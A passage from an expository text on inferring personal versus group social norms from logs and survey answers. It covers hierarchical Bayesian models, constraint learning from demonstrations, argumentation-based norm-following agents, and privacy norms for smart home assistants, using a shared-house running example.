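| 20 yes, 20 no | 0.49 to 0.51 |

A single probability of 0.5 could describe all three rows. The width of the interval shows whether the assistant should ask more people or accept that the answers really are divided.

Members can seem to disagree when the program combines their answers about different contexts. Suppose four residents all say that people should take their shoes off in the hall but not in the conservatory. If the assistant combines all eight answers, the interval is 0.44 to 0.56, which looks like disagreement. If it separates them by room, the intervals are 0.8 to 1 for the hall and 0 to 0.2 for the conservatory. People in the photograph experiments also distinguished between places, accepting 99% of the actions listed for the library but only 43% of the actions, such as running and eating, that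 others had listed for different scenes.

The method can give each source a weight, so a librarian could count for more than a child running between the shelves. The designer must choose the weights, and Sarathy and colleagues treated everyone in their data as equally reliable. The method can also count an observed action as an endorsement, so being quiet in a library would count as support for the norm of being quiet there. That seems risky given the Saudi study, because people may comply with a rule they privately reject.

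An assistant could avoid this by storing observed actions separately from members' answers and keeping two intervals for each rule. One would combine answers to the own-view question and show how common the personal norm is. The other would combine answers to the group question and show whether members expect compliance from one another.

### When the system cannot ask anyone

Sometimes the members have left or don't want to answer questions, as with the family whose assistant logs phone use. An analyst then has to infer the norms from behaviour, as people do when they join an unfamiliar group. According to *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, people treat norms as constraints shared by everyone in the same context, and separate the influence of norms from that of individual desires. A model based on this idea predicted very well which norms people inferred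 in two scenarios. This result shows how people reason about norms, but not whether their conclusions are right.

The records may contain answers that members gave to somebody else. If a new housemate once wrote "Do I need to take my shoes off?" in the group chat, the replies are evidence about the group's norms. Agreement is particularly useful when several people express it in front of the others, because everyone then knows what the others expect.

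The analyst may also be able to ask similar people outside the group, as Krupka and Weber did when they used one set of students' answers to predict another set's choices. The analyst could ask 100 other families whether using a phone at dinner is inappropriate, and whether they think most families would agree. The answers would show how common the personal norm is elsewhere, and so how likely four relatives are to share it without a family rule, but they would not reveal rules peculiar to this family.

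If the tie remains, the analyst should record the rule as a candidate norm, along with both explanations and the question that would distinguish them. For the phones, the question could be "Would the others mind if you used yours at dinner?" Someone in the family may be willing to answer it later.

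## Estimating personal and group norms together

An assistant that can't question the residents can still fit a two-layer model to a log that records their names. The model estimates how often each resident takes their shoes off and, at the same time, how much the residents differ. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner assumed that everyone follows one shared set of norms, but a two-layer model doesn't have to.

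### Two distributions with the same average

In the first layer, each resident i has a compliance rate θᵢ, the probability that she takes her shoes off at any one entry. In the second layer, a distribution describes how these rates vary across residents. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). The larger the sum a + b, the more alike the residents' rates are.

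Beta(16, 4) and Beta(0.4, 0.1) both have a mean of 0.8, but compliance varies much more between residents of a house under the second. Under Beta(16, 4), about 86% of residents comply between 60% and 90% of the time. Under Beta(0.4, 0.1), about 67% comply more than 90% of the time and about 9% comply less than 10% of the time.

The difference matters as soon as somebody new moves in. If she has complied s times and kept her shoes on f times, her predicted compliance rate is

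(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The second layer therefore acts like imaginary earlier entries. Beta(16, 4) counts as 20 entries, and Beta(0.4, 0.1) as half an entry.

| What the new resident has done | Prediction under Beta(16, 4) | Prediction under Beta(0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Complied once | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Kept her shoes on once | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Kept her shoes on three times | 0.70 | 0.11 |

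Under Beta(16, 4), whatever makes people take their shoes off affects all of them about equally. The cause could be a house rule that everyone follows loosely, or a floor that is too cold for socks one evening in five. A single breach is weak evidence about the person, so the assistant should still expect her to comply next time.

Under Beta(0.4, 0.1), most residents comply either almost always or almost never, so one breach is strong evidence of which kind the new resident is. This pattern could mean that most residents share a personal norm, or that the house has a rule that a minority ignores.

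An analyst can estimate a and b from the log instead of picking them by hand, either by finding the values that make the whole log most probable or by giving a and b prior probabilities of their own and updating everything together. The lax house and the divided house each have 160 compliant entries out of 200, but their records favour different values. The lax house's record is about 600 million times as probable under Beta(16, 4) as under Beta(0.4, 0.1), while the divided house's record is about 3 × 10²¹ times as probable under Beta(0.4, 0.1) as under Beta(16, 4).

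### How many entries each member needs

The analyst can't separate the two distributions with one entry per resident, just as one entry each wasn't enough to tell the lax house from the divided one. With more entries, the analyst can count the residents with unanimous records, who always complied or never did. The table gives the expected number of these residents out of ten.

| Entries per resident | Unanimous records under Beta(16, 4) | Unanimous records under Beta(0.4, 0.1) |
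|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

If the analyst has five entries per resident and chooses Beta(0.4, 0.1) when at least six of the ten records are unanimous, she will be wrong about 12% of the time when the truth is Beta(16, 4) and about 5% of the time when it is Beta(0.4, 0.1). With 20 entries per resident and a cut-off of three unanimous records, both error rates are about 1% or less. For a house of ten and a single yes-or-no act, five entries per resident is roughly the minimum, and 20 is comfortable. For a rule that applies only in wet weather, she would need that many entries recorded in wet weather.

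More entries can't make up for having few members. Even if the analyst knows for certain that eight of the ten residents comply, a 95% confidence interval for the share of compliers among people who might live there runs from 49% to 94%.

When a member has few entries, the model relies more on data from everyone else. This usually improves the estimate, but it can hide an unusual member. Under Beta(16, 4), a resident who has kept her shoes on at all five of her entries still has an estimated compliance rate of 16/25, or 64%. If she is following a personal rule, the model will need many more entries to reveal it.

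### Moral judgements

Cognitive scientists have used two-layer models, which they call hierarchical Bayesian models, to study how people learn what others value. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) wanted to explain how a child could learn this from a small number of choices. In their model, an agent weighs its own welfare against that of others, giving separate weights to kin, members of the same group, people in general, people who return favours directly, and members of a wider cooperative community.

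The weights are added together, so an agent that puts 0.3 on kin and 0.1 on people in general values a brother at 0.4 and a stranger at 0.1. This lets a learner predict how the agent will treat a cousin it has never met.

Each agent's weights come from a normal distribution around the average for its group:

Wᵢ ~ Normal(W_norm, Σ)

where Σ describes how much members of the group differ. The learner doesn't know W_norm in advance, so it estimates the group's average and each agent's weights together.

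Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, whose weights they had set. The learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, an average of 25 to 100 per agent. Most of those decisions were made by its own kin and group, as they would be for a child. It quickly learned the weights of its kin and group but stayed very uncertain about the other group. It also identified the members of the cooperative community much sooner than the pairs of agents who returned each other's favours, because such pairs were rare.

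The researchers gave the learner each person's group membership. They also kept Σ fixed, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method would work in a group as divided as one where eight members always comply and two never do.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted a similar model to real people's judgements from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, the car can stay on course and kill one set of people or swerve and kill another.

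The model gives each respondent weights on 18 features, such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. It adds up the weighted features of those who survive if the car swerves and subtracts the same total for those who survive if it stays. If the difference is U, the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve is

1 / (1 + e^−U)

so a difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. As before, each person's weights come from a distribution around a group average. The model also learns which weights go together. People who put a high value on saving infants probably also put a high value on saving pregnant women, so an answer about one is informative about the other.

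The researchers tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people. They fitted it to each person's first eight judgements and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with simpler models, including two that gave everyone the same values and one that estimated each person separately.

The two-layer model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew, while the model without links didn't improve because it couldn't use one person's answers to learn about another. Eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 weights, so much of what the two-layer model inferred about each person must have come from the rest of the sample. The two-layer model also did better than the models with one set of values for everyone, which is evidence that the personal differences were real.

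Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the average in the second layer the "group norm". But respondents said what they themselves thought the car should do, not what others expected, so the average summarises personal norms. A model like this, fitted to the anonymous answers of the men in Riyadh, would describe their own views correctly but miss their mistaken beliefs about one another.

In a newer experiment, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025, *Inferring Hidden Motives*) collected data closer to expectations. Participants alternated between dividing money themselves and predicting how another player would divide it, so the researchers could estimate a person's preferences separately from her beliefs about other people's preferences. At the start, participants expected others to be mostly self-interested, and to dislike having less than the other player more than they disliked having more.

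In a shared house, the predictions would have to be about rules, because a belief about what others want is different from a belief about what they think people should do.

### Constraints shared by people with different goals

Robotics researchers often want to find constraints, which are things people avoid whatever their goal. Suppose residents cross the living room on their way to the kitchen, the balcony or the laundry, and nobody steps on the white carpet. No single destination explains all those detours, so a rule about the carpet becomes more likely.

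*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) introduced the problem of learning a constraint that holds across tasks, with the example of a car that has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. In a later method, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows the goal of each task and has recordings of an expert doing it. The method then works as follows:

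1. Start with a guess at the constraint.
2. For each task, work out the best way to reach the goal without breaking the guessed constraint.
3. Compare these solutions with what the expert did. If the solutions gain by going somewhere the expert avoided, change the constraint to forbid it.
4. Repeat with the new constraint, using the data from all the tasks together.

One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. There were ten tasks with different starting points and destinations. With data from only one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks, because it treated places the expert had no reason to visit as forbidden. With data from all ten, it approximately recovered the maze.

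The researchers also tried learning a constraint from each task separately and averaging the ten results, which didn't work. An analyst who wants to know what residents have in common should likewise fit one model to all of them, because separate fits can each contain different mistakes.

Recovering the exact constraint takes a very wide variety of tasks. The proof requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, so even a grid of 36 squares with five possible moves would need 180. Far fewer tasks may be enough if the aim is only to behave acceptably in new tasks of the same kind. The number needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the permitted error quadruples it.

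In this method, goals differ between tasks, not between people, and the method considers only constraints that the demonstrations for every task satisfy. If we treated each resident as a task, it would correctly exclude Ana's personal rule about the carpet if the others regularly walked across it. But it would also exclude a real house rule that one resident always ignored, and it would keep a personal norm that all ten residents happened to share. Robotics researchers still use the method. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts it to learn safety limits for control systems.

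Nobody knows the residents' goals for certain, and those goals may differ between residents. Estimating goals and constraints together is harder because many combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out. For example, Ana may walk around the carpet because of a rule or because she dislikes how it feels.

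Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to estimate both. They assume that the demonstrators fall into a few types with different preferences, but that all of them obey the same constraints. The recordings don't show who belongs to which type. The program repeats these steps:

1. For each recorded path, it calculates the probability that each type would have produced it.
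2. It updates its estimate of each type's preferences, giving more weight to the paths that probably came from that type.
3. It looks at the squares that nobody visited and closes the one whose closure makes the recorded paths most probable. It continues until the improvement is too small to count.

The test used a 6 × 6 grid of grass, rocks and water. One type of walker liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter the water. The program learned from ten paths of each type that the water was off limits. It also marked as off limits several ordinary squares that no walker had happened to visit.

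The third step explains these errors. Closing an unvisited square always makes the recorded paths more probable, because it leaves the walkers fewer alternatives. Suppose one path in 20 would normally cross a certain square. Twenty paths would all miss it by chance 36% of the time, but closing it makes the record about 2.8 times as probable. The program has a threshold for rejecting small improvements, but some evidently passed it. In a house, the same error could produce rules against using the spare room or coming in through the window.

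Shah and colleagues' program also rules out any constraint that someone has broken even once, so it could never infer a no-shoes rule in a house where two people wear shoes indoors. It would have to treat a personal norm as a preference, but a personal norm common to every type would look like a shared constraint.

### Different constraints in a mixed group

If the residents may be following different rules, the constraints themselves have to vary. In 2023, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, presented a method for recordings from several types of agent with different constraints and no labels. It alternates between sorting the recordings and learning the rules:

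1. A statistical model learns which situations and actions are typical of each type.
2. The program assigns each complete recording to the type that fits it best. It doesn't classify individual actions, because agents with different rules often behave identically for long stretches.
3. For each type, it infers a constraint by comparing the recordings with simulated behaviour that pursues the same goals.
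4. It trains a simulated agent of each type to obey its own constraint and to behave differently from the others, then starts again.

In one set of experiments, two types of simulated robot had opposite constraints, such as having to avoid opposite ends of the track. The table shows how often the trained agents broke their type's real constraint, compared with agents trained by a method that assumes all robots share the same constraint.

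| Simulated robot | Qiao and colleagues' method: first and second type | One constraint for everyone: first and second type |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% and 0% | 100% and 50% |
| Ant | 0% and 0% | 0% and 67% |
| Swimmer | 55% and 28% | 79% and 100% |
| Walker | 31% and 25% | 100% and 100% |

The improvement was large, though violations by the swimmer and walker remained common. The method also recovered when the researchers gave 20% of the recordings the wrong type in the first round. However, these robots moved in opposite directions, so their types were much easier to separate than those of residents who differ only in what they do with their shoes. A log with names helps because the program can sort people instead of single recordings, so Ana's Monday and Tuesday entries always get the same type.

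Qiao and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on recordings of traffic on German motorways. They looked for one type of car that keeps at least 20 metres from the car in front and another that keeps at least 40. The agents trained to imitate the more cautious type mostly kept more than 40 metres from the car in front. The researchers mention that their method ignores interactions between agents. This is a serious gap for norm mining, because objections and apologies are interactions.

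### Smaller groups within a group

The drivers who keep 40 metres apart form a cluster, a set of members whose behaviour fits the same rule. They probably don't know one another, and nobody expects them in particular to keep that distance. A cluster becomes a smaller group with its own norm only if its members expect one another to follow the rule. In Bicchieri's definition, the population P can be part of a house or all of it.

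Suppose four of the ten residents never run the washing machine after 9 p.m., and those four are exactly the ones who live upstairs. If late washing had nothing to do with where people live, the chance of this match would be 1 in 210, because there are 210 ways to choose four people from ten. Coincidence is a poor explanation, provided the analyst had planned in advance to compare the floors. If she tried 15 different sets of four people, chosen by age, job, workplace and so on, the chance that one of them would match by coincidence is 15 in 210, or about 7%.

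Ruling out coincidence doesn't establish a norm, because the upstairs residents may have something else in common. Perhaps the machine stands directly under their bedrooms. The following evidence would help to decide:

| What happens | The upstairs residents have their own norm | They only share a reason |
|---|---|---|
| One of them washes late | Others upstairs object, even if it didn't disturb them | Only someone it disturbed objects |
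| The machine moves to the cellar, where nobody can hear it | Late washing stays rare for a while | They start washing late |
| Someone asks them what the others upstairs expect | They name the rule | They have no particular answer |
| A heavy sleeper moves in upstairs | She changes after seeing the others or hearing an objection | She washes whenever she likes |

The upstairs residents may instead think that nobody in the house should wash late, and object to anyone who does. They would then share a demand on everybody, like Ben's, which the downstairs residents don't accept. The record of who objects to whom would show this, because the upstairs residents would also complain about downstairs residents who wash late.

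Two clusters with the same rule may still be separate groups. Chandrasekharan and colleagues grouped subreddits whose moderators would probably remove the same comments, but the members of two such subreddits may never meet. The two subreddits would then have separate norms with the same content, and either norm could change without affecting the other.

A clustering program will return as many clusters as the analyst requests, even if the residents' compliance rates vary smoothly from 60% to 90%. Comparing the results for one, two and three clusters is a useful precaution if the comparison is made on people whose data were not used in the fit.

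### Adding reactions and expectations

In all these models, the quantity that looks most like a group norm is what the members have in common, either the average in the second layer or the shared constraint. This similarity between members doesn't show that they expect anything of one another.

The same kind of model can include evidence of reactions. Each resident would have a second rate, the probability of objecting when they see a breach. Suppose each of the eight residents who take their shoes off has seen 12 breaches. Together, they objected on nine of these 96 occasions, an average rate of about 9% regardless of who objected. If all nine objections came from Ben, his rate would be near 75% and everybody else's near zero. If they were spread over seven or eight people, the model would estimate a low rate for all of them, which would be much better evidence of a group norm.

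*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) shows how much reactions can add. In its robotics experiment, a robot had to work out a partner's physical limitations from recordings of earlier joint tasks. The error was the share of the description of those limitations that the robot got wrong. In one arrangement of two robot arms, including the other robot's behaviour roughly halved the error, compared with using only the behaviour of the robot that had the limitation. In another, where the arms could move around, the error fell from 0.190 with one recording to 0.009 with eight. These limitations weren't norms, but the principle should carry over, since the way housemates respond to Ana may reveal a rule that her own behaviour doesn't.

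The model can also include each resident's answers to the own-view question and the group question, and then estimate how both vary across the house. The assistant could also let people correct its estimates. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fitted a model to each participant's judgements in an experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people. In one version, the participant then saw the model's main inferences in ordinary language and could confirm or remove each one. That would be a good way to check the personal layer, but only answers about the other residents would help with the group norm.

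### Checking the model

A model with two layers can fit one layer well and the other badly, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough.

Tests of these models should leave out some members entirely, as well as some acts by the others. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left out five judgements by each person but gave the model eight others by the same person. This tests how well the model predicts people already in its data. In the divided house, even a model that treats every resident separately would pass such a test, although it learns nothing about the group.

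To test the second layer, the analyst should leave out one resident completely, fit the model to the other nine, and then predict the missing resident's entries one at a time, updating after each. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole record. Suppose the missing resident has 20 entries, and compare the two Beta distributions with a model that gives everybody the same fixed rate of 0.8:

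| Record of the missing resident | Fixed rate of 0.8 | Beta(16, 4) | Beta(0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes shoes off | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.59 |
| Never takes shoes off | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.056 |

All three give the same prediction for the first entry and differ only from the second on, so a test that used one entry from each missing resident would show no difference between them. The analyst should repeat this for every resident and add up the logarithms of the scores.

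An analyst can check inferred norms against the true ones only in a simulation, where the analyst sets the true norms. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set group averages, Shah and colleagues set shared obstacles, and Qiao and colleagues set a different constraint for each type. To test a method for the shared house, the analyst could simulate 1,000 houses with no house rule about shoes, in which each resident has an 80% chance of holding the rule personally, and 1,000 houses with a house rule that 80% of residents follow.

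The simulated logs should have the same number of residents and entries as the real one. If they record only compliance, the two sets of houses will look alike, and any method will report a group norm about as often in one set as in the other. The analyst can then add objections or answers to the simulation and see how many the method needs to distinguish the sets.

The analyst can check whether residents really differ by reassigning the entries to residents at random, which should remove any real differences. In the divided house, the number of compliant entries per resident has a standard deviation of 8. After shuffling, it would be about 1.7, the variation expected from chance alone. The fitted value of a + b should also become very large, because shuffling makes the residents alike. If the fit to the shuffled data still shows strong personal differences, they are an artefact of the model.

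The analyst should shuffle only among entries made in similar conditions. If Hugo works nights and comes home when the hall is coldest, he may keep his shoes on more often than the others even if his attitude to the rule is the same. This would look like a personal difference if the analyst shuffled all the entries together, but not if they shuffled day and night entries separately.

Shuffling can reveal personal differences, but it can't show that personal norms are absent. In the family where nobody uses a phone at dinner, every record is the same before and after shuffling, even if all four people are following rules of their own.

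## Using mined norms in systems that serve people

When a message arrives during dinner, the assistant in the family where nobody uses a phone at dinner must either read it aloud or stay quiet. Either way, it acts as if it knew whether the family has a rule, though it may not. A system that acts on mined norms can make two kinds of error, and they harm different people.

A system overgeneralises if it treats one person's norm as the group's. Suppose the assistant in the shared house infers a house rule from Ben's nine complaints. It reminds Jonas about his shoes every evening and asks Gita's guests to leave theirs at the door. The assistant is then enforcing Ben's rule on everyone else, and Ben never had to persuade anyone to accept it.

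The assistant undergeneralises if it treats a group norm as one person's. Suppose the house does have a rule against noise after 10 p.m., but only Iris has ever mentioned it. The assistant records it as her personal norm and runs the robot vacuum at 11 p.m. whenever she is away. This wakes housemates who also hold the norm but had never shown it, because nobody had broken it in front of them. A newcomer who asks the assistant about noise will also get the wrong answer, and her housemates will blame her when she acts on it.

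People tend to notice undergeneralising, because somebody will probably complain about the vacuum. Overgeneralising can go unnoticed, because the system's own reminders can produce evidence for the rule. In the divided house, reminders might get the two who wear shoes indoors to comply half the time. Overall compliance would then rise from 80% to 90%, and a program that counts entries would count the increase as more support for the rule. The log should mark every entry that followed a reminder, so that an analyst can leave it out. This won't remove the effect completely, because a habit may outlast the reminders.

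### How sure the assistant needs to be

Let p be the probability that a candidate norm really is a group norm. Acting on it costs F if there is no such norm, and ignoring it costs M if there is. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means

p > F / (F + M)

The costs in this table are invented, but their proportions seem plausible.

| Decision | Cost of acting on a rule that doesn't exist (F) | Cost of ignoring a real rule (M) | Act if p is above |
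|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the robot vacuum in its dock after 10 p.m. | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ask a guest to take her shoes off | 4 | 1 | 80% |

If each rule is 50% likely given the evidence, the vacuum should stay in its dock and the assistant should say nothing to the guest, so the two rules need different probability cut-offs.

The assistant can also ask a resident. Suppose asking carries a loss of 0.2 on the same scale and settles the matter. With the guest at the door, the expected loss is p for staying silent and 4(1 − p) for speaking up. Both exceed 0.2 when p is between 20% and 95%, so the assistant should ask anywhere in that range. When the loss from asking is this small, there are few situations in which the assistant should act on a guess.

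These costs are averages, which can hide a much higher cost to one person. Suppose one guest in ten can't stand safely without her shoes, so F is 50 for her instead of 4. The average F rises to 8.6, but the threshold rises only from 80% to about 90%. A well-supported rule would still pass, and the assistant would still ask her to take her shoes off. She needs an exception to the rule, which a higher threshold can't provide.

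### Arguments about whether a norm applies

Exceptions are central to π-NoCCHIO, the architecture for norm-following agents that Alcaraz proposes in his thesis. It joins an agent that learns from rewards to a component that judges the agent's actions. The name combines π, the usual symbol for an agent's policy, with Pinocchio, the puppet who chases rewards while a cricket advises him on right and wrong.

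The judging component contains an avatar for each stakeholder, which is a model of the arguments that the stakeholder would make. In Alcaraz's main example, the agent is a self-driving taxi, and the stakeholders are the taxi company and law enforcement. One norm forbids the taxi to stop on the road. After each action, the program does the following for every norm:

1. It turns the new situation into simple facts, such as "on the road" and "parking within 40 metres".
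2. It works out which arguments these facts give each avatar. The company's avatar has the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which is an exception to the norm. The law-enforcement avatar has the argument that there is parking nearby, which attacks this exception.
3. It combines the arguments and decides which to accept. It accepts any argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever that argument attacks, and then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected. The result is called the grounded extension.
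4. If it has accepted the norm and the agent didn't comply, it sends the agent a violation signal of −1. Otherwise it sends 0.

A taxi that stops on the road beside a nearly empty car park commits a violation, because the nearby parking defeats the exception for taxis. If two arguments attack each other and neither defeats the other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines the outcome. The process is a fixed calculation in which the stakeholders take no part, although Alcaraz describes it as a debate.

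The agent learns two things about each action: how much reward to expect and how many violations. Alcaraz gives these figures for a taxi with a customer waiting nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h, over the limit | 80 | 1 |

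The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of these, so it drives at 50 km/h. Alcaraz argues against subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a large enough reward could make any violation worthwhile. He also offers a version that tolerates a small margin of expected violations. In a simulated town with three norms, the agent learned within two million steps to avoid violations and still earn close to the maximum reward.

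Alcaraz wrote those three norms himself. If a mining program supplied them and included a personal norm by mistake, the calculation would favour that norm from the start, because it accepts every argument that nothing attacks. Suppose the list for a household robot includes Ben's rule as "no dirty wheels in the hall", and the other residents' avatars contain nothing about wheels. The robot would treat the rule as binding and put it ahead of all its tasks. Because the calculation treats a missing objection as consent, overgeneralising is the more likely error.

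### Why the users' norms have to be mined

A manufacturer can pay specialists to write its avatar, but Alcaraz points out that users may lack the time and expertise to write theirs, and may overlook something important if they try. He suggests extracting a model of users from existing behavioural data, since they tend to behave in similar ways. This would save a lot of work, but it is risky when people hold personal norms. A single avatar for "the residents" would mix Ben's demands with Ana's private rule and present the result as everybody's view.

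He also advises that it may be better to avoid mining methods that communicate with people, and that methods that interact with the environment may be unsuitable. His only explanation is a reference to how π-NoCCHIO is supposed to work. The advice fits that design, because an agent may have to choose its next action in under a second, which is too little time to consult anyone, and the mining happens only once, from existing records. Experiments would also harm users by breaking norms.

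Even if a system must make fast decisions, its designer can ask people a few questions before training begins. The answers might be the most useful data the designer collects, since a log of compliance alone can't show whether a rule is the group's norm or a member's personal one.

### Learning the exceptions

The mining method supplies only the norm. A second program, ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star), learns when the norm doesn't apply. Its input is a table in which each row describes a situation and records whether somebody performed a certain act. It then looks for a set of arguments that reproduces those decisions:

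1. Each value of each attribute, such as "weather: wet", becomes a possible argument.
2. The search starts with a graph that contains only the decision it has to explain.
3. It tries graphs that differ from the current one by a single attack between two arguments.
4. It prefers the graph with the fewest wrong predictions. If two graphs make equally many, it prefers the one with fewer attacks.

To predict a new case, the program keeps only the arguments that are true in that case and works out which to accept, as π-NoCCHIO does. In the hall, it might find that carrying heavy shopping defeats the shoe rule, and that a freshly cleaned carpet defeats this exception. A resident could read such a graph and object to it, which is an advantage over a model that gives no reasons.

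Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, on six public datasets. The programs learned from 70% of each dataset and predicted the rest. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | ARIA | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Breast cancer | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| Heart disease | 79.3% | 57.8% |
| Iris flowers | 93.3% | 96.0% |
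| Wines | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| Thyroid disease | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Average | 91.5% | 89.5% |

ARIA's higher average depends entirely on the heart disease data. On the other five datasets, the SVM averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. Losing two percentage points may well be acceptable in return for a model that people can read.

The comparison does not test whether ARIA can separate personal norms from group norms. Classifying a flower or a tumour involves no norm, and none of the datasets describes a group whose members hold rules of their own. Alcaraz also tried ARIA on 200 decisions from the Moral Machine website, and it reached 98.4%. That task is closer to norms, but the answers reflect only personal ones.

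Exceptions can be personal too. If only Hugo keeps his shoes on when he is carrying shopping, and Hugo does most of the shopping, ARIA could learn an exception that applies to everyone. With the resident's name added as an attribute, the graph could contain an exception for Hugo alone, but it would still not show whether his housemates accept it.

### Privacy norms for home assistants

A home assistant needs rules about what it may share and with whom, and researchers have studied both general norms and individual users' preferences. *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,738 people, about half of whom used such an assistant. The survey drew on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the context. The theory describes each flow by its sender, recipient, the person it concerns,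 the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. For example, sending somebody's shopping history to her partner differs from sending it to an advertiser in the recipient.

Each participant rated how acceptable flows were in 24 of 120 scenarios. Most scenarios covered several recipients or conditions, so the survey produced 292,478 ratings, or about 168 per person.

The recipient mattered most. When the recipient was another person, a model that used only the recipient and the type of information correctly classified 71.6% of the non-neutral ratings as acceptable or unacceptable. Accuracy rose only to 72.9% when the model also used whether the scenario stated a purpose and nine personal characteristics, such as age and concern about data collection.

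The model can't show that individuals hardly differ, because it had no separate term for each participant. Two people of the same age with the same general attitudes may still disagree about what a housemate should hear. With 168 ratings per person, a two-layer model could have estimated how much such people disagree.

Abdi and colleagues also looked for general rules, using association rule mining, the same technique as in the example of the restaurant newcomer looking for the tipping norm. They aimed for rules that about two-thirds of the relevant ratings supported, and found 17, five of which are in the table. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the share of all ratings for the same kind of recipient (either people, or companies and agencies) that had the same verdict as the rule.

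| Rule | Ratings that agree | Same verdict overall |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with a partner is acceptable | 70.6% | 38% |
| Sharing with close friends for no stated purpose is unacceptable | 69.3% | 62% |
| Sharing banking details with other people is unacceptable | 87.0% | 62% |
| Sharing with neighbours is unacceptable | 87.5% | 62% |
| Sharing with advertising agencies is unacceptable | 85.9% | 65% |

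The rule about partners is informative, because people are much more willing to share with a partner than with others. The rule about close friends adds little, since people rejected most flows anyway.

All these rules leave some people who disagree. An assistant that shared information with partners by default would go against 29% of the ratings. If wrongly sharing something is five times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the assistant should share only when the probability that sharing is acceptable is above 83%, so 71% isn't enough. For some people, the harm would be far greater. Abdi and colleagues warn that partners and close relatives sometimes use smart devices to spy on or abuse people, and they want users to be able to change the defaults.

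Participants judged what was acceptable for their own data, so the 17 rules summarise personal norms that many strangers share, not group norms in Bicchieri's sense. The rules could give an assistant sensible starting probabilities for a new house, but they don't show what the residents expect of one another.

Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, give each user a separate set of norms and predict the missing ones from similar users. Preferences range from −1, for complete disapproval, to 1, for complete approval. In their example, three users have views on who may receive their data:

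| User | Assistant's manufacturer | Internet provider | Makers of add-on apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | −1 | −1 | Unknown |
| User 2 | −1 | Unknown | −1 |
| User 3 | 1 | Unknown | 1 |

The program adds up the differences between two users' answers to the questions both have answered. The total is 0 for users 1 and 2, and 2 for users 1 and 3. The program therefore uses user 2's answer to predict that user 1 would not want app makers to have her data, and records a prohibition. With more users, it would average the answers of all those similar enough to user 1.

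In this example, the prediction is correct, but asking user 1 directly gives the wrong result. She wants to use an app, so she automatically agrees to its request. Serramia and colleagues argue that people tire of privacy questions and often accept whatever lets them continue, as they do with cookie banners.

Adding up differences can overstate the similarity of users who have answered few of the same questions. Someone who shares only one question with Ana and agrees with her on it has a difference of 0. Someone who agrees with her on 19 questions and completely disagrees on one has a difference of 2, so the program would rank that person as less similar to Ana. Requiring a minimum number of shared questions would help.

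Separate norms work well for data about one person, but a recording from the hall may contain several voices. In *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024) look for the smallest number of norms that covers as many preferences as possible among a device's users. This may be a sensible way for a device to decide, but the result is a rule that a program has chosen, not a group norm. If eight residents want the assistant to keep recordings and two don't, a rule allowing it would match 80% of their preferences but still keep recordings of the two who object.

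Visitors have even less say. In *Owning and sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed ten people who lived with a voice assistant and nine visitors. They note that everyone who lives in or visits a shared space becomes an indirect user of the device there, which raises the question of consent. The owner's preferences can't stand in for theirs. *Who Cares?*, a survey of 761 people in the United States by Frik, Zhan and colleagues, points out that bystanders' preferences vary and may differ from those of the main users.

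### Keeping track of whose norm it is

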